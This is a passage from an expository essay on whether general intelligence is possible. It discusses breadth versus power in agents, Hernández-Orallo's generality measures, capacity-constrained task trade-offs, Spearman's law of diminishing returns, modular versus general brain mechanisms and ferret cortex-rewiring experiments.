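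Gyges treats this as another counting argument. Almost all of the 10<sup>270</sup> possibilities are nonsense that no sensible program would check, and similar remarks tend to have similar suitable replies. A phone's autocorrect also has a huge number of possible texts to choose from. It could never check them all at each key press, but it doesn't need to in order to do better than chance.

This reply is right about the weak point, although the proof is more than a counting argument. The proof shows that an efficient method for solving the learning problem in general could also solve another problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. That would be decisive if, to succeed, AI developers needed a method that worked for every possible relation between situations and behaviour. The flour supplier's secret discounts already show that no such method is likely to exist.

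The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy made this objection precise in a rebuttal published later the same year. He found that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. Human behaviour is one distribution, or a family of them, and it might be much easier to learn than the hardest cases. Guerzhoy saw two barriers to repairing the proof. It would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is a hard case, and it would have to account for the learning system's inductive biases, which determine which distributions the system learns easily.

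So neither the theorem nor the rebuttal establishes whether learning human-like behaviour is tractable. Answering that question takes evidence about real learners and real human behaviour. The existence of intelligent people doesn't settle it, because each person starts with a brain that evolution shaped over a very long time, whereas van Rooij and colleagues were writing about what learning from data can achieve.

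### The price of flexibility

A more moderate argument is that broad agents are possible but need more time, memory and energy than narrow ones. The most flexible kind of agent has separate parts for predicting what its actions will do, making plans, and judging the results. It can take on a new goal by changing only the part that judges results. But it has to learn many facts that its current goal doesn't require and make a new plan every time.

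An agent with one goal can save this effort by learning directly which action to take in each situation and forgetting everything else. But if its goal changes, much of what it has learned may be useless.

Suppose the baker needs 20 hours to learn the map of the town, and then 10 minutes to plan each new delivery round. Without the map, the baker needs 2 hours of trial and error to learn each round. Learning the map saves time overall only if the baker has at least 11 rounds to learn.

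| Different rounds over the years | With the map | By trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 | 21 hours 40 minutes | 20 hours |
| 11 | 21 hours 50 minutes | 22 hours |
| 100 | 36 hours 40 minutes | 200 hours |

Learning the map wastes 18 hours if a baker's customers never change, but if the rounds keep changing, it saves time from the eleventh new round on. A baker can also compromise by learning only the streets in one district, or by planning a new round once and then following it out of habit.

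An agent can thus give up some flexibility to save effort, and different agents do this to different degrees. Full generality is at one extreme and would take a prohibitive amount of effort. People and large neural networks both seem to be somewhere in the middle, since they can apply some of what they know to new goals but also rely on habits that suit only the old ones.

This is the most convincing argument from limited resources, but it also rules out the least. It makes general intelligence a matter of degree. If the curve is steep, a slightly broader agent will need far more resources, and we should expect many narrow systems. If it is shallow, one broad system could do much of the work of many specialists. A trade-off can exist without being steep, and the table shows that the steepness can change with the variety of problems an agent meets.

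### General-purpose compressors

Defenders of general intelligence sometimes compare it to file compression. No compressor can shrink every file, because there are too few short files to give each original a different compressed version. Yet people use general-purpose compressors every day on letters, spreadsheets and computer programs. These compressors work because the files people want to store contain repeated patterns. Most possible files are random, but a compressor doesn't have to shrink those to be general-purpose in the ordinary sense of the term.

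The analogy is very good as a reply to the no-free-lunch argument. The compressor fails on nearly all possible files, but it is useful because it works on a wide range of real ones. The analogy also shows that breadth can come with very little loss. If a compressor can't shrink a file, it can store the original with one extra bit to mark it as uncompressed, so it loses only one bit on a random file of any length.

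A specialist may still compress its own kind of file better. But one could put ten specialists into a single program, try all of them on each file, and use four bits to record which one did best. The result would be at most four bits longer than the best of the ten, though the combined program would need more memory and take about ten times as long to run. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, the general-purpose compressor LZMA2 even did slightly better than PNG on images and FLAC on speech, without containing any specialists.

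The analogy is less helpful for understanding power. Ordinary compressors look for fairly obvious patterns, such as repeated passages. Such a program would shrink a text file of a million digits of π by a little under 60%, almost entirely because the file stores each digit as a full character. A mathematician could replace the file with a few lines of code that generate the digits. The compressor is broad, but it misses a rule that a more powerful agent would find, and finding such rules requires the enormous search times.

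Compressing a file also doesn't involve action. A compressor can try a bad method first without damaging the file, whereas a baker who tries a bad method can burn down the bakery. Compressors show that a method can handle many kinds of data using little time, memory and energy, so limited resources don't rule out breadth as such. But they don't show that one agent with limited resources can be both broad and powerful.

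### Intelligence as adaptation under scarcity

The AI researcher Pei Wang reverses the sceptics' argument by defining intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has fixed computing power. New problems can arrive at any moment, with any content, and the system has to answer before it has considered everything relevant.

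By this definition, AIXI isn't intelligent, because it has unlimited time to evaluate every possible future and never faces the limits that make intelligence necessary. It therefore isn't an ideal that real agents approach as their computers get faster. An enormous table listing the right response to every situation wouldn't be intelligent either. A baker who has ten minutes to replace a missing ingredient, and knows only half the relevant facts, has to decide what to think about and what to ignore. Wang counts doing this well as intelligence, even if a reasonable answer turns out to be wrong.

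Wang's definition of intelligence fits poorly with the claim that finite resources make general intelligence impossible. If he is right, an agent without such limits would have no use for intelligence, so the limits can't be a reason to deny that it exists. His definition also does not require optimal performance on every task, and much of the argument about finite energy depends on that requirement.

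But a definition can't establish that any system has much breadth. A thermostat that slowly adjusted to one household's habits would adapt with very little knowledge and almost no computing power. It would have some intelligence in Wang's sense but would be useless in the bakery.

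## Are breadth and power independent of each other?

In the forum exchange about whether any efficient algorithm behaves intelligently across many domains, the participant who separated breadth from power called them "orthogonal", meaning at right angles, with one axis running from narrow to broad and the other from weak to powerful.

Another participant agreed and gave examples. Evolution is broad but weak, because it has produced wings, eyes and immune systems, but very slowly. Expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, are narrow but powerful. Humans are both broad and powerful, and something that is neither hardly counts as intelligent.

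### Three readings of "orthogonal"

"Independent" means at least that breadth and power are different concepts, which the examples show. It could also mean that an agent with a fixed budget doesn't have to give up one to get more of the other, or that the two are uncorrelated, so that knowing an agent's breadth doesn't help us guess its power. The examples don't establish either of these stronger claims. Height and weight are different things, and some short people weigh more than some tall people, but taller people still tend to weigh more.

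There can be a trade-off between breadth and power even where the two are positively correlated. Suppose three bakers have 10, 20 and 40 hours a month for practice, and each spends half the time learning new kinds of work and half improving their bread. The more hours a baker has, the wider their range and the better their bread. Yet each baker faces a strict trade-off, because an hour spent on bread isn't available for anything else. If all three had 20 hours and divided them differently, the baker with the widest range would make the worst bread.

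One agent can be both broader and more powerful than another even if each agent has to trade breadth against power. So the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others doesn't show that brains avoid this trade-off.

The sceptic argues that an agent spreading finite energy over many tasks must trade power for breadth. Pointing out that breadth and power are different concepts doesn't answer this, because different things can still compete for the same limited resource. Rent and food are different things, for example, but a family on a fixed income that spends more on rent has less left for food.

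The conceptual distinction is still useful. *General intelligence* advises against treating "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" as the same idea, because a machine could be one without being the other in theory, and possibly in practice. For example, a machine might handle everything people handle but do all of it a little worse.

### What losing at chess shows

LeCun's remarks about chess conflate breadth with power. "Chess. We suck," he said on the podcast, according to The Decoder, and he said the same of Go. His explanation, that people search slowly and have too little memory, concerns only how well they play. Losing to a chess engine shows that human power at chess is limited, but it is very weak evidence that humans are narrow. A person who has never seen chess or draughts can learn the rules of both in an afternoon, while the engine can't play draughts unless somebody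 reprograms it.

LeCun could reply that chess is only one of many such defeats, and that together they show how little people can do. Whether they show this depends on what counts as handling a task. If it means matching the best machine, then chess was within human breadth only until engineers built a good enough chess computer, even though people themselves hadn't changed. By that standard, human breadth will keep shrinking as long as machines improve. A fixed standard avoids this odd result. One example is learning a game well enough to beat someone who moves at random, which people can easily do in chess and Go.

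A task that people couldn't learn at all would be much better evidence of narrowness. LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve is such a case, because he claims the visual cortex would never fully adapt to it.

### Two agents with the same average

Breadth depends on a standard of success, so it isn't entirely separate from power even as a concept. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a report on how to measure generality, illustrates this with two agents that attempt the same five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The first agent gets 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the second gets 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the standard deviation is about 0.04 for the first agent's scores and 0.4 for the second's.

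Hernández-Orallo finds the first agent intuitively more general. But if we count the tasks each agent can handle, which one is more general depends on the score we require.

| Score needed to count as handling a task | Tasks the even agent handles | Tasks the uneven agent handles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 4 |

An employer who needs adequate work on every task will find the even agent broader, while one who needs excellent work will find the uneven agent broader. Two people may disagree about whether humans are general only because they set different pass marks.

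We could avoid choosing a pass mark by using the spread of an agent's scores, with a small spread indicating generality. But the spread also depends on how large the scores are. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019), one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent has the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but because its scores are doubled, their variance (the square of the standard deviation) is four times as large. Dividing the standard deviation by the average corrects for this, but makes little sense on tests where scores can be negative.

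If tasks are scored only as passes and fails, the variance adds no information beyond the pass rate. An agent that passes a proportion *r* of its tasks has a variance of *r*(1 − *r*), so two agents that each pass 80% have a variance of 0.16, whichever tasks they pass. If scores can also fall between 0 and 1, an agent with an average score of *r* has a variance of at most *r*(1 − *r*). An agent that averages 0.99 therefore has almost no room to be uneven. Near the top of a test, more power brings more evenness because the scores have a maximum, so this evenness doesn't reveal how the agents work.

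Tasks also differ in difficulty. We expect any agent to do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, so if a test includes both, a very small spread in its scores would be strange. Being able to add but not solve differential equations doesn't make a child narrow.

### Generality when tasks differ in difficulty

Hernández-Orallo's solution is to call an agent general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. He first counts a task as solved if the agent can be relied on to do it well enough, for instance by succeeding at least 70% of the time. Let *s*(*h*) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty *h* that the agent solves. Its capability is the area under the curve of *s*:

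*C* = ∫ *s*(*h*) d*h*

The next quantity gives more weight to successes on harder tasks:

*m* = ∫ *h* · *s*(*h*) d*h*

Both integrals run over all levels of difficulty from zero up. Spread and generality are then

spread = √(2*m* − *C*<sup>2</sup>)

generality = 1 / spread

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty *C* and nothing beyond it, then *m* is *C*<sup>2</sup>/2, the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. An agent with the same capability that fails some of these tasks must make up for them by solving harder ones, which increases *m* and so lowers its generality.

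Suppose there are twenty kinds of task, such as baking, bookkeeping and chess, and all twenty are equally common at every level of difficulty. The formulas give these results for five agents:

| What the agent can solve | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 kinds, up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 10 kinds, up to difficulty 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1 kind, up to difficulty 100 | 5 | 21.8 | 0.05 |
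| All 20 kinds, up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | Infinite |
| All 20 kinds up to difficulty 5, and one of them up to 100 | 9.75 | 20.7 | 0.05 |

The first three agents have the same capability but very different generality, so the measure separates two things that an average would merge. It also distinguishes agents that the variance can't. Four of the six imaginary agents that Hernández-Orallo plots have a variance of 0.24, but their generality ranges from 0.50 to 3.98.

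Comparing the first agent with the fourth shows that capability can grow without any loss of generality. Hernández-Orallo proves this for any agent. If we raise the difficulty of everything it can solve by a fixed amount, and let it solve every task in the gap this leaves at the easy end, its capability rises by that amount and its generality doesn't change. In his plots, an agent with a capability of 10.50 and another with 14.51 both have a generality of 3.98. He takes this to indicate that systems can become more general and more capable, but it shows only that the definitions allow it, not whether a real agent can do it with a fixed budget.

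Hernández-Orallo's generality isn't the same as breadth. The last agent in the table can do everything the first can, and is also brilliant at one kind of task. It is no less broad than the first, but its generality is 0.05 rather than infinite. A machine could plausibly improve in ways that have this effect. *General intelligence* suggests that an advanced AI might easily write code without bugs by giving itself specialised algorithms. If it kept all its other abilities, most people would say it had become more powerful and no narrower.

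At the other extreme, an agent that solves nothing has a spread of zero, so the formula gives it infinite generality. Hernández-Orallo accepts a similar consequence in his 2019 paper, where he defines a general agent as one that does similarly well, or similarly badly, on a wide range of tasks. An agent that is perfect at everything and one that is "calamitous" at everything are then both completely general. This makes sense if generality means evenness, but sceptics of general intelligence don't deny that an agent can fail at everything, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of capability.

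The measure also depends on how we rate the difficulty of tasks, for example by how many members of some population can do them. By human standards, walking across a cluttered room is easy and calculus is hard. LeCun cites Moravec's paradox, which observes that computers long ago mastered tasks people consider highly intellectual, while robots still can't do what any cat can. A machine rated on the human scale will therefore look very uneven. People would also look uneven on a scale based on what is hard for machines, since they would solve some of the hardest tasks and fail at easy ones like long division without paper. Both scales are legitimate, but they give different answers about who is general.

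By another theorem, if two agents both have infinite generality, the more capable one can solve every task that the other can. So if each of two agents can do something the other can't, at least one of them has gaps. For example, programs in the general video game competition play many different games, and Hernández-Orallo reports that different programs are best at different games. People and chess engines can also each do things the other can't. The theorem doesn't identify which agent has the gaps, but a program that can only play chess obviously has many.

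### One score for both

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence does the opposite and combines breadth and power in a single number. It multiplies the agent's reward in each environment by a weight that is larger for simpler environments, and adds up the results. Suppose there were only four environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and a maximum reward of 1 in each.

| Agent | Rewards in the four environments | Score |
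|---|---|---|
| Mediocre everywhere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perfect in the simplest, useless elsewhere | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Useless in the simplest, perfect elsewhere | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

The two agents have equal scores, even though the first has breadth without much power and the second has power without breadth. Raising a reward from 0.5 to 0.75 in the simplest environment adds 1/8 to the score, as much as going from complete failure to perfection in one of the two most complex environments.

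Legg and Hutter wanted a single ranking of all agents, so they had to decide how much breadth is worth how much power, which they did through their choice of weights. But we can't tell from the score whether agents have to give up one to gain the other, because very different combinations of breadth and power can produce the same total.

### Is it cheaper to be broad or narrow?

When the effort available to build a mind is fixed, whether breadth reduces its power depends on how much effort each ability takes. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with three designs for a mind, all supposed to take the same effort to build. Their scores in three kinds of intelligence are (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). The post measures a mind's overall power by multiplying its three scores, which favours balanced minds. The products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most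 specialised design is still the most powerful.

The result depends on the assumed difficulty of building each design. If every point were equally hard to add and each design had 30 points in total, the balanced design would again score 1,000, while a specialist with (20, 5, 5) would score only 500. The post offers two suppositions about why specialisation might be as easy as in its example. A high level of social intelligence might be easy to build but depend on a delicate balance that any improvement in spatial intelligence would upset. Or it might be easier for a machine to improve itself in a narrow domain.

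Hernández-Orallo gives a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a task's difficulty measures the effort it takes to solve. Then, among agents with the same capability, the one that solves every task up to a certain difficulty solves tasks with the lowest average difficulty. In the earlier table, the agent that handles all twenty kinds of task up to difficulty 5 has an average of 2.5, while the agent with the same capability that handles a single kind up to difficulty 100 has an average of 50. On this reasoning, an agent gains capability with the least effort by learning the easy tasks of every kind first.

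He applies this to evolution. If three situations are equally common in an animal's life, and the two easy ones together take as much effort to master as the hard one, we should expect natural selection to favour an animal that masters the easy two. This reverses the sceptic's claim that limited resources lead to specialisation.

The argument works only if solving a hard task is worth no more than solving an easy one. A surgeon who can perform one very difficult operation may be more valuable than someone who can put a plaster on any cut. The argument also treats each task's difficulty as fixed, but practice makes similar tasks easier. Someone who has spent ten years on chess will find a hard chess problem easier than a moderately hard plumbing problem. So limited resources alone don't favour either breadth or specialisation, and we also need to know how the tasks relate to one another.

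### When tasks compete for a limited capacity

In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when that happens. They wanted to explain why some animals have much more general abilities than others. Chimpanzees have at least 20 foraging techniques suited to local conditions, while koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves. The no-free-lunch theorem can't explain the difference, because it assumes all tasks are equally likely.

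Their simplest example is an agent in a corridor. If two rewards are both to the right, the agent can collect them by always moving right. If one is to the left and the other to the right, it has to change direction at some point, so its choice of action has to depend on its situation. An agent that can't keep track of its situation has to choose one direction, and gains one reward at the expense of the other.

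Britain and France have opposite rules about which side of the road to drive on, but a driver who knows which country they are in can follow both rules perfectly. If the two countries are equally likely, keeping track of which one it is takes one bit of information.

An agent can also have less than one bit of information. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1959, limits how accurate a compressed description can be. Suppose a driver spends equal time in each country but has only a vague impression of which one they are in. With half a bit, the driver can be on the correct side at most 89% of the time, and with a tenth of a bit, at most 68%.

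Turner and colleagues apply this theory to an agent that tries to imitate the best possible policy. The agent can't represent its situation *S* in full, so it uses a simplified version, *S̃*. For instance, it may treat several positions as one. The lowest average error it can achieve with *R* bits is

D(*R*) = min E[KL(π\*<sub>*S*</sub> ‖ π<sub>*S̃*</sub>)], subject to I(*S*; *S̃*) ≤ *R*

Here π\*<sub>*S*</sub> gives the probability of each action under the best policy, and π<sub>*S̃*</sub> gives the agent's own probabilities. KL measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the best policy's, and I(*S*; *S̃*) is the number of bits that the simplified version contains about the real situation. The minimum is over all ways of simplifying. Turner and colleagues prove that the reward the agent loses by simplifying is at most proportional to the square root of D(*R*).

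They define a task's complexity as the smallest *R* for which the error is zero. An agent with that much capacity can do every part of the task as well as an agent with no limit, so breadth doesn't reduce its power. Breadth and power trade off only when the agent's capacity is below the task's complexity and different parts of the task call for different actions.

### Specialists, generalists and hedgers

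Turner and colleagues used a three-by-three grid to find out what agents do when their capacity is too low. The agent starts in the centre and can move up, down, left or right. In each trial, a goal appears in one of two places, and the agent receives a signal that indicates which. They varied where the two places were, and made the two goals either equally common or split 70 to 30. They then calculated the best policy at several levels of capacity.

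With enough capacity, the agent always went straight to the correct goal. With less, its behaviour depended on where the goals were.

| Position of the two goals | What happens at low capacity |
|---|---|
| Opposite edges, equally common | The agent moves towards each goal half the time |
| A corner and the edge next to it | It favours the edge, which is closer, and does so even more if that goal is also more common |
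| Neighbouring corners | It loses less than one might expect, because some moves help it reach both goals |
| Opposite corners | It moves almost at random |

The agent specialized only when one goal was easier to reach or more common than the other. When the goals were equally good, it pursued both and did a mediocre job of each. So a shortage of capacity can produce either specialists or agents that are broad and weak, the combination the forum participant saw in evolution.

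Conflict between the goals mattered as much as the complexity of the task. When the goals are at opposite edges, one bit of capacity is almost enough for perfect behaviour, since the agent only needs to know whether to go up or down, but performance collapses below one bit. Goals at neighbouring corners make the task more complex, yet a low-capacity agent does better with them than with goals at opposite edges. Turner and colleagues conclude that whether an agent with many goals can excel at any of them depends on the goals.

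Part of the tendency to hedge comes from how the model measures error. Suppose an agent has no information and only one chance to choose, and the goal is on the left 70% of the time. If it always goes left, it is right 70% of the time. If it goes left with 70% probability, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The second policy still scores better in the model, because the penalty is infinite when an agent gives the correct action zero probability. Hedging makes more sense on the grid, where an agent that sets off in the wrong direction can turn back. But where a first mistake is final, we should expect more specialists than the model predicts.

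The model is also very simple. It has 18 possible situations, and the agent never has to learn anything and can't shift its capacity from one part of a task to another. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model fits some facts about animals. They say that the mosquito most people have encountered specialises in humans, while a generalist mosquito in Africa feeds on many species, including cows, birds and lizards. According to one hypothesis, humans became a speciality because they are unusual prey, for example because they are hairless. The model predicts specialisation when one target offers a much larger reward than the others, but the researchers used the mosquitoes to illustrate their results, not to test them.

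Even so, the model implies that a sceptic who claims finite resources force agents to specialise would have to show that real tasks exceed the agent's capacity, that they demand conflicting actions, and that some are much more rewarding than others. A baker who learns to judge when a rye loaf is done can use much of that skill on wheat, so there may be little conflict between the two tasks.

### Do abler people have more uneven abilities?

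The claim that breadth and power are uncorrelated is about populations, so we can test it by comparing weaker agents with stronger ones. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman, the psychologist who discovered the general factor, divided people who had taken several mental tests into a low-ability group and a normal-ability group. The average correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group. A person's result on one test therefore predicted their other results less well in the normal group. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns, and many later studies found it too.

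If the pattern is real, people may gain power partly by adding special skills, which would make their abilities more uneven as their power grows. Hernández-Orallo reports that Detterman and Daniel offered an explanation in 1989, in which some central mental processes contribute to every task. If these processes work badly, they limit performance on every task to roughly the same level, but if they work well, a person's other strengths and weaknesses become visible.

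Others doubt that there is anything to explain. Abler people may find ordinary tests so easy that they can answer without much thought, and so without using their general ability. When Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the other, the correlations were higher, rather than lower, in the abler group.

Arthur Jensen objected that the abler groups in these studies usually varied less in ability than the less able ones, which alone can lower the correlations. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability and a separate knack for that test, and the knacks have a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 3, the correlation between two tests will be 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In a group where general ability has a variance of 1, the correlation will be 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The knacks vary just as much in both groups, so people in the second group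 are no more uneven across tests than those in the first.

Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in two sets of artificial agents: entrants in the 2015 general video game competition, and very simple programs acting in artificial worlds. Each of these worlds was a row of cells that changed by a fixed rule. Spearman's law did not appear in either set. He had considered that the opposite law might hold for machines, with abilities becoming more closely linked as agents get better, but the results didn't clearly support that either. Because he had tested only two settings, he called for more experiments.

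## Do brains run one general learning mechanism or many special ones?

People learn to bake bread, keep accounts and fly aeroplanes. They might do this with one general learning mechanism, or with many special ones that evolved for particular jobs and now serve new ones. Evolutionary psychologists have argued for many special mechanisms, while some neuroscientists think a single circuit repeats across the surface of the brain. Both sides can accept that people are good at a wide range of things, but they disagree about what makes this possible.

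### The case for many mechanisms

A *domain-specific* mechanism handles one kind of problem, such as choosing a mate, while a *domain-general* one applies the same procedure to every kind. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that natural selection shaped the mind to solve the problems our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced. Where two problems need different solutions, two specialised mechanisms will do better than one compromise. For example, the taste preferences a woman uses to choose food would serve her badly in choosing a mate. Bodies have a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons for the same reason.

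Their main example is the vervet monkey, which has a different alarm call for each of its three main predators. Vervets climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand on their hind legs to look for a snake. A single alarm would be less useful, because the monkeys wouldn't know which response was needed.

This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, since generality seems to mean doing each thing worse, but the theorem concerns all possible problems, and our ancestors didn't face all of them. The vervet example also shows only a need for three responses. One learning procedure could acquire all three if it could tell leopards from eagles, just as a driver who knows which country they are in can follow both British and French rules.

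Yudkowsky has objected to the comparison with organs. The heart pumps blood whatever the animal is doing, not only when it is running down prey. Memory and the ability to form categories could be specialised in the same way, each doing one job for every domain.

Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved. They point out that learning by trial and error requires a definition of error, which differs between domains. For example, an animal's genes spread better if it helps its close relatives but avoids mating with them. This is convincing as an argument about motivation. Even a perfect learning algorithm would need something to make sugar pleasant and injuries painful, and evolution had to supply it. But many special drives could all train the same general learner.

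Another of their reasons is that some useful facts can't be learned in one lifetime. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a tendency to help relatives can spread only if

cost to the helper < relatedness × benefit to the relative

where we measure costs and benefits in offspring. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman three children and give him four more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, and 3 is more than half of 4, so a tendency to help in such cases would die out. Yet her brother would gain from the help. So would their mother, who is equally related to all the grandchildren and would have one more of them. Both have evolved to encourage the woman to help too much, so she can't learn the right rule from them. Natural selection can find it, by comparing the results of different tendencies over thousands of generations.

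This shows that evolution can supply a useful prior, but not that each prior needs its own learning mechanism. A child might be born wary of snakes and then use the same procedure to learn that grass snakes are harmless as it uses to learn about bread.

Their remaining reason is closest to the no-free-lunch theorem. A mechanism with no built-in content has to consider every alternative, and the number of alternatives explodes. That would make a domain-general mechanism hopeless if "domain-general" meant having nothing to guide the search, but an inductive bias, such as a preference for simple rules, can guide the search without belonging to one domain. Yudkowsky even uses the explosion to argue for general learning. Compared with chimpanzees, he argues, people can learn far more tasks that our ancestors never faced, and there are too many such tasks for evolution to have built a mechanism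 for each.

Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, as long as specialised ones surround them. They also accept that people play chess and program computers, though they call our performance at such things "generally poor and uneven". They suggest that studying the mind through chess is like trying to understand a toaster by using it as a paperweight. The comparison is apt if we want to know what selection designed the mind to do, but general intelligence is about what an agent can do, whether or not it was designed to do it.

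It is also unclear how many mechanisms would count as "many". *Domains, Brains and Evolution* notes that psychologists seldom give a principled definition of a domain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's influential 1983 account of mental modules listed nine typical features, such as speed and automatic operation. *Modularity in cognition* argues that critics neglect what evolutionary psychologists mainly mean by a module, a mechanism specialised for some function. By this loose definition, a general learning mechanism could itself be a module, with learning as its function.

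### Hanson's doubts about a grand theory

If the mind is a collection of special tricks, there may be no general principle of intelligence to discover. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He asked readers to imagine a grand theory of "betterness" that would let us improve everything at once, and wrote that we have little reason to expect one because what counts as better depends mostly on what people want. He thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be similar. It might exist, but it probably wouldn't give us much new power.

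A participant in the forum exchange about general intelligence replied that a large part of being better at things is inductive inference, or predicting from past data. The participant said that this isn't a matter of human taste and that Solomonoff had already provided a powerful theory of it, but conceded that the theory doesn't immediately lead to a way of building an intelligent machine.

That concession supports much of Hanson's argument, since a theory that no computer can run adds little practical power. But a shortage of useful theory is weak evidence against a general mechanism. Evolution produced brains without any theory, and engineers can improve a learning system by trial and error before they understand why it works.

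### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that one basic circuit repeats throughout the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. He had found in the 1950s that its cells are organised in vertical columns, and the sheet has similar layers almost everywhere. On his hypothesis, the visual and auditory areas perform much the same operation and differ mainly in their connections. An auditory area that received signals from the eyes should then start to behave like a visual one.

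Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested this on ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). The day after birth, they removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which passes signals from the ears on to the cortex, and destroyed one of the places where fibres from the eyes usually end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. The researchers left the connections between the thalamus and the cortex intact.

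When the ferrets had grown up, Sharma and colleagues showed them stripes at various angles and recorded how the cortex responded. In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Cells with similar preferences sit together, and in some places the preferred angles turn around a central point like the blades of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex had all these features, but they were less orderly.

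| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to stripes | Tuned to angle | Tuned to angle, just as sharply | None found |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Areas that prefer one angle | Small, regularly spaced | Larger, less regular | None |
| Clusters of cells linked to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

These results come from small numbers of animals. The maps, for example, are based on four rewired ferrets and three normal ones.

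A companion study from the same laboratory tested what such ferrets could see. The researchers trained them to respond differently to sounds and lights, then showed them lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights, not the one for sounds. They could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though the stripes had to be coarser than a normal visual pathway needs. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets could barely detect the lights but could still hear. Mriganka Sur, who worked on both studies, told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than the visual cortex.

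Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the auditory cortex helped these ferrets to see. But they point out that an animal can detect a light without using cells tuned to angles, so the test didn't show that the new tuning was useful. They suggest that the auditory cortex applied an operation it already had, such as detecting a signal, to a new input. In a similar experiment, rewired hamsters learned to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, which is better evidence that a rewired cortex can support detailed vision.

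Makin and Krakauer argue that a patch of cortex can't take on just any job, even early in life. One of their examples is a study of mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch that processed touch from a single whisker. Neighbouring cells didn't switch to that whisker. Some already responded to it, and these grew more responsive only after researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on the one that remained.

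Their objection counts against the view that the cortex is a blank slate, but it is compatible with Mountcastle's hypothesis. If auditory and visual areas can perform similar operations on whatever signals arrive, they may well share a basic circuit. The ferrets' imperfect maps suggest that each area also has its own built-in biases. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* reports that cells in the auditory thalamus kept their usual arrangement even after the rewiring.

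Age also makes a big difference. Wandell (2009) reports that adults who lose an occipital lobe, which contains the visual cortex, usually go permanently blind in half of their visual field. But some children born without one can see the whole field.

The experiments don't refute LeCun's claim that nobody with a scrambled optic nerve would ever learn to see properly. The ferrets' new connections still formed a map of the visual field, so the cortex received its signals in a fairly orderly arrangement and didn't have to learn which fibres belonged together.

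Even if the neocortex were uniform, the whole brain would not be a single mechanism. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, has about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and its circuit is very different from the neocortex's. Older structures deep in the brain help produce hunger, fear and other drives. A brain could therefore have the special motivations that Cosmides and Tooby require and still do much of its learning in one kind of circuit.

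### What correlated test scores show

The general factor, which summarizes the correlations between mental tests as a single score for each person, looks like more direct evidence for a single mechanism. It typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in people's results on a broad set of tests of abilities such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and mental rotation.

To see how such a figure arises, suppose there are ten tests and the correlation between any two of them is 0.4. The best single summary of the ten results is then their average (after putting all the tests on the same scale), and it accounts for

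(1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10 = 46%

of the total variance. The remaining 54% comes from narrower abilities and from chance.

These figures describe differences between people, not the learning mechanism inside each person. If everyone in a town had the same ability, there would be nothing to correlate and so no general factor, even if they all used the same general learning mechanism. A general factor can also appear without a general mechanism. In the discussion below *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one commenter observes that a person who weighs 500 pounds will usually lose to someone who weighs 150 at tennis, sprinting and football, and that a bad leg is a handicap in almost every sport. Such differences make sporting abilities correlate, even though people have no general mechanism for sport.

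Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor could result from many small, unrelated processes. If the brain has 100 of these processes and each test uses 50, chosen at random, two tests will share about 25. The correlation between them will then be about 25/50, or 0.5, even though no process is used in every test.

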